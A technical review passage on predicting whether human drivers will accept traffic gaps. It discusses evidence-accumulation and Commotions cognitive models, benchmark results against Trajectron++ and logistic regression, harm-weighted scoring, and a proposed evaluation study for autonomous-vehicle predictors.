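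Both methods train a model that forecasts the ego vehicle's own path, not the paths of other drivers, which makes it more of a planner. A wrong forecast for the waiting car affects that car only through the planner's response. To train a predictor in closed loop, engineers would therefore need simulated drivers who respond as real ones do, including the few who pull out late. Neither study reports collisions separately for edge cases.

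### Evidence accumulation

Psychologists have studied how people make quick decisions for decades, and a predictor could use what they know. In an evidence-accumulation model, a driver doesn't judge the gap once and then act. The driver keeps collecting noisy impressions that favour going or waiting:

evidence after the next moment = evidence so far + average trend + random noise

The driver goes when the total reaches an upper limit and waits when it reaches a lower one. A large gap tends to push the total up and a small gap to push it down, but noise can carry it to the opposite limit. The same driver may therefore accept a gap one day and refuse it the next.

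In the simplest version, the gap doesn't change while the driver decides, and the trend is proportional to how much the gap differs from 5 seconds. The probability of going is then

1 / (1 + e^(−k × (gap − 5)))

where k depends on the noise and on how much evidence the driver requires. With k = 0.69, drivers accept 20% of 3-second gaps and 80% of 7-second gaps, as in the earlier example, and 6% of 1-second gaps.

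This is the same formula as logistic regression on gap size, so here the theory doesn't improve predictions of what drivers decide, but it does help predict when they decide. Drivers decide quickly when the evidence clearly favours one side and slowly when it is balanced, so some drivers facing a borderline gap will still be undecided at the critical time. The model can therefore give late turns a sensible probability even if the training data contains hardly any, whereas a purely statistical model would need examples of them.

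### The Commotions model

The Commotions model, named after the research project that produced it, builds evidence accumulation into a fuller account of two drivers meeting. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, turned it from a tool for explaining behaviour into a predictor. At each moment, the simulated driver goes through the following steps:

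1. The driver perceives the other car's position with some error.
2. The driver imagines going first or second, with various ways of accelerating and braking.
3. The driver rates each option, with penalties for hard manoeuvres, delay and breaking traffic rules.
4. The driver estimates what the other driver is likely to do, assuming that the other also prefers good options.
5. The driver adds the new ratings to earlier ones and changes course only if another option has become clearly better.

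Repeating the simulation many times gives a probability. If the simulated driver reaches the contested space first in 30 runs out of 100, the model predicts a 30% chance that the driver will accept the gap. The original program was too slow for repeated runs, but Schumann and colleagues made it about ten thousand times faster.

The Commotions model was compared with Trajectron++ and logistic regression on the roundabout and left-turn data from the earlier benchmark, and on UDISS, a simulator dataset of crossings at right angles. On random splits of the roundabout data, the Commotions model had an average displacement error of 1.08 metres, against 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression.

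The Commotions model predicts whether and when the driver will go, but doesn't produce paths on a real road. Two copies of Trajectron++ supply the paths, one trained on accepted gaps and the other on rejected gaps, and the Commotions prediction determines which copy to use. The 1.08 metres is therefore the result of a hybrid, and shows that knowing when a driver will go helps a neural network predict the right path.

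On the critical split, the counterpart of the benchmark's extreme split, the results were mixed:

| Critical split | Commotions significantly better | No significant difference | Commotions significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against logistic regression (11 comparisons) | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Against Trajectron++ (11 comparisons) | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The first row supports the idea that theory makes a model more robust, though this kind of split puts models that rely on gap size at a disadvantage. The second row shows no advantage over a neural network from 2020. Schumann and colleagues note that Trajectron++ received positions in two dimensions, while the Commotions model received only distances along each road. Logistic regression improved in some comparisons when they gave it the richer input, so the Commotions model might have improved too.

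Its limits are fairly severe. It considers only two vehicles and only their current positions and speeds, so it can't account for a pedestrian in the side street or a driver who has crept forward over the last second. It works only where there are a few distinct options, such as going or waiting. It also can't be trained by the usual gradient methods, which makes it awkward to combine with a network.

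Schumann and colleagues suggest building the cognitive assumptions into the design of a predictor. For example, a network could estimate the trend from the whole scene, including the map, the pedestrian and the driver's head direction, and an accumulation process could turn that trend into a decision and its timing. An engineer could test whether the theory contributes anything by replacing the accumulation process with an ordinary output layer and training on the same data. The hybrid should do better mainly on late decisions, where the planner needs the improvement. If it does better only on average displacement error, the theory isn't helping with those decisions.

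### Data and scores that are still missing

All of these methods have too few examples of drivers who accept a gap after the critical time. The roundabout recordings contain only 33, and UDISS contains none. The left-turn data has many more, but they come from a driving simulator, where people may take more risks because nobody can get hurt. More drone recordings of busy roundabouts and unsignalised left turns would help more than another large collection of ordinary traffic.

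Researchers also lack a measure of how similar a test case is to the training data. LongComp offers a starting point, because it uses only past observations to summarize each road user's motion in 16 numbers and its surroundings in another 16. A tester could use these numbers to calculate the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The tester would then need to check on new recordings whether a model's errors grow with that distance. If they don't, the 32 numbers fail to capture what makes a case unfamiliar.

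Scores also need to reflect what a mistake does to the drive. The simplest such score adds up the harm:

harm per encounter = (misses × harm of a miss + needless stops × harm of a stop) / encounters

Suppose two predictors are run on the same 100,000 waiting drivers. Predictor A misses one late turn and causes 5,000 needless stops, while Predictor B misses three and causes 1,000.

| Harm of a miss, in needless stops | Predictor A, total harm | Predictor B, total harm |
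|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,100 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 31,000 |

Predictor B is better in the first row and Predictor A in the second. The first row would suit a vehicle with strong emergency braking, in which most misses do no damage. No single ranking can be right for every vehicle, so researchers should publish misses and needless stops separately and let each manufacturer apply its own weights.

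### A study that would settle the question

One study could show how current predictors do on the decisions that matter at the junction. It would need to combine features that existing tests have only separately:

1. **Models.** The study should include Trajectron++, as a link to the 2023 benchmark, along with Wayformer, ADAPT, SAML and a cognitive hybrid. Constant-velocity extrapolation and a model that uses only gap size would serve as reference points.
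2. **Cases.** The testers take every encounter in which another car could still cross the ego vehicle's path at the critical time, whatever its driver then did. They publish the selection rule before running any model.
3. **Separation.** They keep whole junctions out of training, so that no model has seen the same drivers or the same layout. They also report how similar each case is to the training data.
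4. **Timing.** Every model forecasts at the critical time, less its own computing time.
5. **Scores.** The testers fix the braking threshold on separate recordings. They then report missed drivers, needless stops, the AUC, and calibration among the low probabilities where the threshold lies.
6. **Closed loop.** They run the same encounters in simulation, with each predictor feeding the same planner, and count crashes, hard stops and seconds lost. A planner that slows for every waiting car provides the comparison.

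Replayed and simulated drivers each have the flaws described earlier, so the testers should run each encounter in the last step twice, once with the recorded movement and once with a simulated driver who reacts, and publish both results. If the predictors rank differently in the two runs, the ranking depends on the simulated drivers.

The rule of three gives the number of late drivers needed. The last column assumes late drivers are as common elsewhere as in the roundabout data, where drivers accepted 33 of the 946 gaps still open at the critical time.

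| Late drivers tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Encounters to record |
|---|---|---|
| 33 (the existing roundabout data) | 9% | 946 |
| 300 | 1% | about 8,600 |
| 600 | 0.5% | about 17,200 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | about 172,000 |

The third row matches the 0.5% limit in the earlier example of a manufacturer's safety calculation, and would need about 18 times as many recordings as the existing roundabout data. Collecting them would be a large project for a university but a modest one for a company with a fleet. A single miss would raise the number of late drivers needed from 600 to about 950. At junctions where only one waiting driver in 1,000 pulls out late, finding 600 late drivers would take 600,000 encounters, so the testers should start at places where people often take short gaps.

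The results would also show which kind of research to pursue. If the models' probabilities are right but the models can't distinguish late drivers from the rest, researchers should work on cameras and on planners that slow down early enough. If the probabilities are much too low, researchers should next try reweighting and more recordings. If the forecasts are good but the drives are no faster or safer than with the planner that always slows down, the planner given those forecasts is not using them.
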